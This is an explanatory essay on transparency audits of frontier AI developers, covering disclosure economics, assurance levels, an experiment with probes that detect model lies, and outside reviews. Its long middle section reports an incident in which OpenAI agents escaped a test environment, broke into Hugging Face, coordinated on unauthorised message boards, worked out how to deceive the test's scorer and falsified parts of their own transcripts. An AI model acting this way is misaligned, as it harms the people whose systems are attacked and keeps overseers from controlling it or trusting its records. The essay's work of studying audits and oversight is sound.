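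For frontier AI, too little testing is probably a bigger problem than unnecessary testing. A test that delays a launch by a few weeks might protect very many people who pay the developer nothing, so the developer is likely to undervalue the test.

Requiring tests as well as disclosure would help only as far as regulators know which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell think mandatory disclosure would be desirable if governments could perfectly regulate what companies find out, but that regulators know too little to do this. For example, US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance for 30 minutes but not for the toxicity of the smoke. A statutory list of AI tests would have similar gaps and would go out of date much faster.

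An auditor can go beyond a list by reporting what the developer chose not to test. Among the fourteen silent developers, this would separate the four that are hiding bad results from the ten that never tested. Polinsky and Shavell's analysis of mandates assumes that the state can at least sometimes determine whether a company has the information, and someone has to make that determination. But reporting that a model is untested gives its developer a reason to test it only if readers hold the omission against the developer.

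Delaying disclosure might also help. Bar-Gill and Porat considered a rule that requires a seller to disclose what it found, but only after the contract is concluded. The seller then has less incentive to investigate than under voluntary disclosure, but more than under an ordinary mandate. The closest equivalent for AI may be to give bad results to the auditor immediately and publish them once the developer has had time to respond. Lower penalties for companies that report themselves would also strengthen the incentive to investigate.

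Developers can't avoid every test. They have to measure the abilities they sell, and a test of coding skill gives some indication of hacking skill. They are most tempted to stay ignorant by skipping tests with no commercial use, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### A choice between audit and liability

Polinsky and Shavell found that mandatory disclosure makes no difference in one case, strict liability, where a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk, and the company has to include the risk in its price. Under a negligence rule, where the company pays only if it was careless, the dilemma over disclosure remains. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group promoting a strict liability bill for catastrophic harm from AI, adds that victims can't prove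 negligence when only a few laboratories have access to the evidence.

In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a 2026 opinion piece for the Wall Street Journal, Harvard economist Roland Fryer suggested letting AI developers choose between audits and strict liability. He criticises existing rules, writing that legal exposure has led companies he works with to abandon hiring algorithms that were more meritocratic than human judgement. Under his proposal, a developer could open itself fully to a certified auditor in exchange for lighter regulation, or keep its information private and accept strict liability, with penalties that match the cost to society. Safe developers should prefer the audit and risky ones should prefer liability, so the regulator can tell them apart by their choices.

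Whether this works depends on the numbers. Suppose a disaster would do $100 billion of damage, and its annual probability is 0.005% for a safe developer and 0.1% for a risky one. Under strict liability, the safe developer would expect to pay $5 million a year and the risky one $100 million. An audit costs $2 million and has an 80% chance of exposing a risky developer, which would then lose $200 million. The safe developer chooses the audit because it costs $2 million instead of $5 million. The risky one chooses liability because the audit would cost it $162 million on average, instead of $100 million.

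If auditors caught only 40% of risky developers, that $162 million would fall to $82 million, and the risky developer would choose the audit too. The scheme also fails if developers can't pay for the damage. If each has $10 billion in assets and insurance, the expected liability is $500,000 for the safe developer and $10 million for the risky one, so both choose liability and neither is audited.

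Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a gentler arrangement in which developers could opt in to certification by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This offer, too, would attract only developers that expect such lawsuits to be expensive.

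Fryer's scheme also requires developers to know how risky they are, and sometimes they don't. Anthropic, for example, had a months-old record of a break-in that it hadn't noticed. A developer that wrongly believes it is safe would at least choose the audit, where somebody might find the problem. But the choice deters a developer that knows it is risky only if exposure would be extremely damaging. A transparency audit could be that damaging only if publication did most of the harm that a penalty would otherwise do.

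## How does an audit turn private knowledge into information others can use?

A transparency audit can influence a developer only through what people read, so the auditor has to find a problem and then disclose it despite opposition from everyone who would prefer to keep it quiet. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, which skipped its test of a new model's hacking ability and reused the previous model's result, now hires an auditor. At this point, perhaps one manager and two engineers know about the shortcut, and nobody knows how the new model would have scored.

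### Agreeing the scope and getting in

The company and the auditor first sign a contract that sets what the auditor will examine and which criteria apply. Even at this stage the auditor may learn, for example, which unreleased models the company has. But the contract is also the easiest place to suppress a finding, because nobody has to hide anything. If it covers only the company's older models, the audit won't cover the skipped test.

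Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to judge a whole company by one part of it. An auditor that tests only the public product, for example, would miss a riskier version inside the company. In one case of a narrow scope, the outside investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in had to keep to seven agreed questions, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen their inquiry as they go, but to write down their tests and success criteria before they see any results.

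The auditor next asks for the release records, the test logs, the model itself and time with the staff. The company can refuse, but a refusal is informative if the auditor is free to report it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst when a company withholds something without a good reason, much as the buyer does in Milgrom's persuasion game. An auditor can do this better than a buyer because it knows roughly what records such a company should have.

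How much access auditors need is still disputed. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. The signatories want these evaluators to see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

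### Where the finding turns up

Some kinds of evidence reveal much more than others. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) divides them into four tiers, and the skipped test would look different in each.

Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows who was supposed to approve the release. Procedural evidence shows how the company carries out its policies, and here it includes a release checklist with a tick beside the cyber test. Operational evidence comes from interviews, message threads and watching people work, and the two engineers explain in their interviews what the tick meant. Technical evidence includes the system logs, which contain no run of the test on the new model. An auditor who stopped after the first two kinds of evidence would probably have concluded that the company kept its promise.

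Managers can suppress evidence by choosing which documents to hand over, and employees can do so by saying less than they know. Homewood and colleagues note that employees might keep quiet because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up would change anything, or own shares that would lose value. Staff who expect an auditor to read their messages may also move sensitive conversations to channels that leave no record. Private interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers help employees speak openly. But employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with their own senior managers, in which case the audit informs the company as well as the public.

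The auditor can also run the missing test, producing information nobody had before. The company could spoil the test by training the model on the auditor's questions, or by giving the auditor a different model from the one it sells. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to look at or keep the questions. They also suggest planting distinctive data among the questions, so that an auditor can later detect whether a company has trained a model on them.

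Auditors rarely have time to check everything. Suppose the framework requires 20 tests, the company skips one, and the auditor checks the logs for five chosen at random. The auditor has a 25% chance of picking the skipped test, so d in the earlier inequality is 0.25. If there is no fine, publication would have to cost the company at least $40 million a year to deter it from a $10 million shortcut, even with annual audits.

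### Holding a company to its own framework

Once the auditor has the evidence, it has to compare it with a standard, such as the developer's own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues propose third-party compliance reviews, in which an independent reviewer assesses whether a developer is following its framework. They use the term "review" rather than "audit" because these assessments are voluntary and usually less formal. By May 2025, 12 companies had published a framework, and two of them, Anthropic and G42, had committed to commissioning such a review.

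The main difficulty is that many promises in these frameworks are too vague to check. A reviewer can grade each promise as it stands, which is cheap and easy to follow but leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgement. Alternatively, the company or a firm it hires can translate each promise into an objective and a set of specific controls, and the reviewer then checks a random selection of them. For the skipped test, the objective might be that every risk rating applies to the model being released. The controls might be that each log includes the model version and that a second person compares it with the release. A third method is to score each process on a five-step maturity scale, from reactive to optimised. This gives the company more guidance on how to improve but costs more and goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

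No single type of firm has all the necessary skills. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms highly for compliance experience and handling secrets, but low for AI expertise. Evaluation organisations such as METR have the AI expertise, but had never conducted a compliance review. Combining the two is the natural solution, although shared responsibility can make it harder to assign blame for a mistake.

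The paper offers companies three increasingly ambitious review packages. In the minimalist one, a Big Four firm reads only structural documents and grades the framework as written, and the company announces that a review took place. This review would almost certainly have missed the skipped test, and the announcement might have falsely reassured people. The middle package adds an evaluation firm, procedural documents, staff interviews and a light set of controls. The company publishes the overall result and gives a summary to customers, industry bodies and government. The interviews alone would make this review far more likely to uncover the skipped test. Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage either package in a first review.

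Even a thorough compliance review does not assess whether the framework is any good, which is left to a separate adequacy review. But a reviewer can list the promises that were too vague to test, which would help a regulator decide what to require.

The timing of reviews can also affect how careful staff are. If reviews take place on a known date each year, staff may be more careful just before them and less careful afterwards. With a review before each major release, the same effect would make staff most careful when the risk is greatest, but companies are likely to resist anything that could delay a launch.

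### From draft to published report

The auditor sends a draft to the company, which should be able to correct factual errors. For example, if the engineers ran a test but saved it under the wrong name, the auditor has to change the finding that they did not run it. But this stage also lets the company bargain over wording, so that "did not run the test" becomes "did not fully document the test". Brundage and colleagues would record the company's objections, include them in the final record where appropriate, and send deadlocks to arbitration.

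Then the auditor writes the conclusion. Besides the findings, a good report covers the scope, anything the auditor could not examine and why, the level of assurance, the reasoning and recommended fixes. At this step the person most able to suppress a finding is the auditor. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines an evaluator who worries that anything short of a glowing report will cost him a job offer and future invitations. He argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, can't prevent the prospect of future access from influencing evaluators now. (How payment affects auditors is a subject for a later section.)

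Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board, relevant executives and in some cases regulators. Other employees and government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version, and the public could receive a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. The directors may first learn about the skipped test from the full report, and the manager who skipped it should not be able to filter what they read. The Forum's signatories want evaluators to be able to report directly to the board for this reason.

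A pilot by METR followed a similar sequence. METR examined the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using non-public information and the companies' models. It prepared a private report for each company, according to its lawyers, Neal & Leroy (2026). The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR published, according to METR's post in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

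That gave the companies considerable power over the public version. But METR states at the top of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where the report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers still have to trust someone about what is missing, but that can be METR instead of the companies.

Other evaluators have had to fight for this. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies wanted strict control until at least October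 5, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). By October 8, however, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved beyond that position.

Anthropic told Reuters that its established evaluators choose for themselves what to publish. With firms that are still getting to know its models, however, it reserves the right to review the report and sign it off. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. Its usual practice is to cut confidential details, and evaluators may tell readers if the cuts are large. The right to sign off a report is more worrying than the removal of details, because a company could presumably stop publication by refusing to sign off.

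Reuters noted that redaction is hard to police because a trade secret can also be evidence of risk. Suppose the auditor found that the new model can break into networks only when it uses a particular piece of the company's software. The software may be commercially valuable, but without that detail readers can't judge how serious the finding is. The Forum's signatories would allow redactions only for specified reasons, such as security and intellectual property, and only through a process with a time limit. The auditor needs the right to tell readers when a redaction removes something that affects the conclusion, no matter who made the redaction.

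### What each level of assurance can rule out

The same finding deserves more confidence if the auditor had more time and better access. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express the degree of confidence. The cost figures are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What it cannot rule out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
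| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Use of the model, some internal documents, key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take more skill to elicit; gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months. Samples of logs, decision records, staff from several teams | Sloppy testing; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
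| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to models and the right to examine any decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring systems or hardware; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

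An AAL-1 auditor would probably accept the ticked checklist, since auditors at this level believe most of what the company tells them. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and reads some of the logs, so it would discover the shortcut if the sample included the cyber test. If the manager had forged a log, discovering that would probably take an AAL-3 audit. AAL-4 is for cases where even AAL-3 is not enough, such as checking whether rival countries are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

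Only the lower levels are feasible now. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year if companies and auditors invested in common methods and ways to protect secrets. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR's pilot suggests that parts of AAL-2 are already practical. METR reports in its *Progress Report* (2026) that it had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to information about how staff used them. But the assessment window was only a month, which is closer to AAL-1.

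Brundage and colleagues estimated that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments started soon. They described AAL-3 as at least very difficult today and AAL-4 as apparently infeasible. For now, a clean audit report is therefore reasonable evidence that a developer has not been careless, but only weak evidence that it has not committed fraud.

An audit's findings also become less useful over time. METR's assessment window closed on March 16 and its report came out in May. By then, the companies could have changed the models or how they used them. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to include the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, and to expire when those conditions change.

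### What access, data and computing power buy

Each step up the AAL scale gives the auditor more of every resource at once, so the scale can't show which resource matters most. Goyal, Cen and Ho tried to separate the effects of each resource in an experiment with simulated audits. The auditor was a small neural network, called a probe, which learned to answer a question about another model.

The researchers varied the probe's access, data and compute. Access was which parts of the audited model's output and internals the probe received. The lowest level was only the final answer, the next was the numerical score or word probabilities behind the answer, and the highest was the hidden layers, which hold the model's intermediate calculations. Data was the number of queries to the audited model, and compute was the number of parameters in the probe. The researchers ran the experiment 64 times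 for each combination, with different random starting points.

| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size (parameters) | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Data and compute |
| Spot a swapped answer | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access |
| Spot a lie | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to one hidden layer |

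In the first task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. For example, average scores of 0.6 and 0.5 give a gap of 0.1. More queries reduced the probe's average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

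The second task simulated a dishonest developer. When the probe sent a query, the developer sometimes returned the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the answer without looking suspicious. The researchers measured the probability that the probe would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that saw only final answers stayed at about 0.5, regardless of its size or number of queries. Access to the numerical score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer another 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Beyond about 100 queries per model, extra data made little difference.

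The third task used real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive, and the probe had to identify the lies without seeing those instructions. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output added 0.13 on average to the probe's score, on the same scale, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92, slightly more than the 0.90 scored by a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. A probe with both the layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

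A probe using only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, and Mistral was the only model where more data could make up for missing access. A rule about what access an audit needs could therefore be wrong for one model if it is based on a study of another.

The probes also did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, such as a model falsely denying that it knew the answer to a harmful question. With the most data and access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, the score was close to 0.5, and extra access lowered it. Goyal and colleagues think the probes may have learned details specific to the lies in their training data. This is a serious problem for auditors, because a model or company may deceive them in unfamiliar ways.

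These results are hard to apply directly to a frontier audit. The classifiers were tiny, with five inputs each, and used artificial data. The dishonest developer could cheat in only one way, by passing off the model's response to a different input as the real one. The researchers also needed to know the right answers to train and score the probes, and their charts of the trade-offs use the best of the 64 runs, whereas a real auditor may get only one attempt. "Compute" meant the size of the probe, which has little to do with the resources needed to test whether a model can hack a network. No amount of any of the resources studied would have uncovered the skipped test, because finding it took logs and interviews.

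The experiment supports the more modest conclusion that rules should set an auditor's access, data and compute together for each type of question. A company that won't reveal its model's internals might offer the auditor many more queries instead. That could be a reasonable trade in a fairness audit, but the extra queries would have been useless in the test for swapped answers.

### Examining secrets without releasing them

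Companies have some reason to worry about giving auditors access. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. There are several ways to reduce this risk, but most make the audit a little less credible.

The simplest arrangement is to keep the material on the company's premises. Auditors read documents in a secure room or on monitored devices, and take away their conclusions but not the files. This is practical now, but it lets the company see what the auditors look at, which may give it time to prepare its answers. Employees may also speak less freely if a colleague is in the room. One measure discussed in the talks that Reuters described was to have company staff observe evaluators as they work.

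Another measure in those talks would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make companies harder to compare.

A company can also restrict the most sensitive material to a few named members of the audit team, known in company mergers as a clean team. The other auditors and the report's readers then have to rely on work they can't repeat. A second team with the same access could check that work, at extra cost.

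The company's own internal auditors, who report to the board, could do some of the work. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, explain that an in-house team reduces the security risk but raises more doubts about independence. They favour having an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists and gives them different levels of access. Outsiders would probably not accept the internal team's word alone, but its word could be useful on material that no outsider may see.

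Technology may eventually reduce the need for trust. In a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip, an auditor can run private tests on a private model without either side seeing the other's material. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

A zero-knowledge proof goes further by letting someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) describe how this could work in AI audits. The developer proves that it knows a secret w for which

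C(x, w) = y

Here C is an agreed computation, x is a public input and y is a public output. If w is the model's weights, x the test questions and y the answers, anyone can check, without seeing the weights, that the model gave those answers. The developer first has to publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, so that it can't switch models later.

These proofs take a lot of computation. Scaramuzza and colleagues tried their system on models for tabular data and on MobileNet-v2, an image classifier that is very small by frontier standards. Proving only a random sample of a model's answers takes less computation but gives the auditor a statistical guarantee instead of a complete one.

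If every published test result had to come with a proof tied to the released model, the manager in the example could not have reused the old result, because its proof would not match the new model's fingerprint. But a valid proof would not show whether the test was too easy, so someone would still have to read the questions.

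## What have outside reviews of AI companies revealed so far?

Several frontier developers have let outsiders examine their models and records. These reviews had no pass mark or penalty, so they offer some evidence on whether a transparency audit would produce information. The most revealing review followed an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents (copies of a model, each working on a task by itself) got out of an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

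### How the facts came out

OpenAI learned of the break-in from the victim, Hugging Face, which announced it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on July 19 led staff, a day later, to evidence that the attackers were OpenAI's own agents, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

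| Date (2026) | What the public learned | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | An autonomous AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| July 21 | The attackers ran on OpenAI models, at least one of them unreleased | OpenAI |
| July 29 | Technical details of the break-in | Hugging Face |
| August 5 | OpenAI's agents had been using improvised message boards since May | OpenAI, at a security conference |
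| August 26 | How many agents took part and why; which warnings OpenAI had missed | METR and Redwood Research; OpenAI |
| Later | Agents linked to OpenAI had hijacked a German website in May | Reuters |

No reviewer discovered these incidents. Hugging Face found the first, and the German one came out only because journalists exposed it, as Mission Local reported. The outside investigators began after the attack was public, so their work shows how well a review can explain a known problem but gives little evidence of whether it would find an unknown one.

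### The terms of the investigation

Goyal and colleagues describe the work by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, as the only external investigation of the incident. The three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, but that OpenAI gave the team free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

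The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the dates, June 26 to July 13.

The investigators did not examine the earlier misbehaviour during training or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, or how well the company investigated and fixed the problem.

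OpenAI gave the reviewers the contents of the agents' main message board (more than 70,000 messages and files) and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. The reviewers also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access to that model too.

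OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, but it had agreed from the start that the investigators could describe their scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They say the report notes any other redaction that was important to their conclusions. One noted redaction removed context about how the main model was trained and used, which would help readers judge how likely something similar is to happen again.

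### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, August 26. The report drew on the investigators' findings, but they had not seen it beforehand and were not asked to confirm its contents.

| Subject | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face server workers and downloaded four private code repositories | About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack |
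| Motive | Finding the solutions to a test | Mainly learning how the test's automated scorer worked, in order to fool it |
| Tampering with records | No attempt it observed affected the logs that graders or monitors see | At least 96 transcripts contained falsified entries, all small and obvious trials |
| Earlier warnings | Missed signs in May, June and early July | Out of scope |
| Causes in training | Cheating and probing of the surroundings increased during training | Out of scope |
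| Repairs | Tighter isolation, more monitoring, a new escalation procedure | Out of scope |

The two accounts of the agents' motive call for different responses. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that asks them to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and return a string of data as proof. Some of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI described the agents as trying to find or steal the solutions. According to METR, the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the right string for any task without solving it. They put most of their effort into making the result look legitimate, because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not switched that check on. If the agents only wanted answers, a company could respond by guarding the answers better. Better guarding would do little about agents that study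 how they are checked and look for ways to deceive whatever is checking them.

The statements about tampering are hard to reconcile. OpenAI's statement could still be correct if its graders and monitors use different logs from the ones it gave the investigators. But METR guessed that a scorer checking the agents' methods would have used transcripts like those. The disagreement is unresolved, and readers know about it only because there were two reports.

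OpenAI itself provided much of the information that reflects worst on it. By late May an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led staff to the test the agents were running, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and on July 11 the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

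So a company's own disclosure can be candid, at least after an embarrassing incident that is already public. But nobody outside the company has checked this part of OpenAI's account. OpenAI also wrote that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but the terms of the investigation kept the investigators from testing that claim. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but their report hardly addressed OpenAI's organisational failures.

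*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI's report also left out the prompt the company had given the agents. But the investigators summarised the prompt, which told the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

### How the findings changed with the data

An appendix to METR's report describes what the investigators knew after each visit. The record is unusually useful because the same people asked the same questions as the evidence grew.

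On the first visit, the reviewers started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received another 200 or so, but the full message board arrived only late on the last day. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. On August 3 they proposed a much broader set of data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gap. OpenAI chose the second option because collecting the data would have taken much longer.

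To measure the gap, the investigators then picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could find transcripts for only three of those. In their second draft, they therefore warned that they probably had transcripts of only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and put the share at roughly 30%. It then gathered nearly 1,200 transcripts using a simple search, similar to one the investigators had proposed, and invited the investigators back.

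With the larger set, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and the likely author of six more. They estimate that they ended up with a little over 90% of the activity on the board. They learned only on this third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier scan for deception had missed. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that their understanding of the agents' aims had "shifted greatly" during that visit. If they had published after the planned two days, their account would have been much less accurate.

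The extra data wasn't the only thing that helped. The investigators also had more time, and by the third visit OpenAI was letting them process text ten times as fast as on the first. But the sampling test takes few resources, and any auditor could copy it. It also seems to have led OpenAI to collect data it had earlier decided not to collect, because otherwise a published report would have included a figure for how much was missing.

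### What the investigators could not do

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), far too much for the three investigators to read. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The model wrote well over a thousand pages, made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious. The investigators did not notice the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have.

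In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) gave OpenAI credit for inviting outside investigators but objected that the company had chosen both the investigators and what they saw. They called the arrangement completely inadequate for keeping advanced AI in check. Cotra, one of the three investigators, agreed that the public should not have to rely on companies to volunteer for such investigations.

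The objection is strongest when applied to the investigation's scope, since OpenAI ruled out the questions most likely to lead to blame. It is weaker when applied to data access, because OpenAI twice gave the investigators more data than it had first offered.

METR also admitted in a footnote that its investigators knew a damaging report could discourage other companies from letting outsiders in, and that this affected judgement calls they made while drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. The investigators stand by their claims, but readers can't learn from a statement about redactions what a reviewer chose to put more gently. Even without a pass mark, the reviewer was still under pressure because the company could decline to invite anyone next time.

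### Why California did not require a report

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define critical safety incidents in the same way.

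Nobody was hurt, so only the fourth category could apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly: it arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception. They thought the catastrophic risk condition was the hardest to meet, because the attack did limited damage and fell far short of mass harm.

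They also noted in July that the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The outside investigation supplied much of the missing evidence sixteen days after the state official gave his view. That evidence may not have changed the answer, since the agents mostly tried to conceal their actions from an automated scorer and only rarely from people. But a developer needs to know quite a lot about an incident before it can tell whether this law applies, and incident reporting is meant to uncover that information.

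Even a mandatory report would have told California little. Arnold and Llerena say the laws require not much more than a date and a brief summary, and KQED notes that such reports go to the state, not the public. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation, and OpenAI has asked the state to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

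### Reviews without an incident

METR has also reviewed risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, looking for weaknesses in the company's case. In the first review, a pilot on the risk of sabotage by AI models, METR (2025) saw the drafts with and without redactions and obtained more non-public evidence by asking about the arguments. Anthropic revised its report several times as a result, and METR revised its review. METR concluded that the redactions were, on balance, justified.

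METR reviewed two Anthropic risk reports in 2026, drawing on the same evidence for both. The first was a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which METR assessed in a February version and then a March version. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. For that assessment, METR had received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). The updated review covers the second report, in which Anthropic assesses the risk from models that automate AI research. METR expected Anthropic to change the public version of that report accordingly.

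These reviews clearly improved the documents, but there is less evidence that they changed a model or a safeguard. They also continue only as long as someone asks for them. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not.

METR's pilot across four companies came closer to predicting trouble. In its May report, METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR had stopped collecting evidence five weeks before the first event in OpenAI's timeline of the Hugging Face incident, so it could not have caught that incident. But its general warning was public by June 27, when OpenAI's responders looked at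 agents using an unauthorised message board and let the test continue.

Pre-release testing by governments seems to lead to the quickest fixes. In September 2025, OpenAI said that the US centre, which had early access to ChatGPT Agent, later found two security flaws in it, and that OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The UK institute tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse using non-public details about how they worked, and its reports also led to fixes. A specific flaw in a product is much easier to act on than a judgement about risk. But these findings go to the developer first, and the public knows about this case because OpenAI chose to describe it.

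### Which features mattered most

The accuracy of the answers in the Hugging Face investigation depended mostly on how complete the records were. Using the main model directly mattered less than one might expect, because the investigators were reconstructing past events that the transcripts recorded. They would have needed the model to find out how it behaves in other circumstances, but none of the seven questions was about that.

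The chance that an audit would find a hidden problem (d in the earlier inequality) was close to zero for anything outside the agreed questions, however skilled the investigators were. A law that guaranteed auditors more access but let the company write the questions would not fix this weakness.

The investigators were free to publish the limits of their review, which informed readers and gave OpenAI a reason to fill the gaps without any threat of a fine. This worked when OpenAI was under intense public attention, with a state hearing under way and rivals disclosing their own incidents. A developer with a problem that nobody has heard of would be under much less pressure, and could choose not to invite investigators at all.

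## What does financial auditing show about disclosure coming before enforcement?

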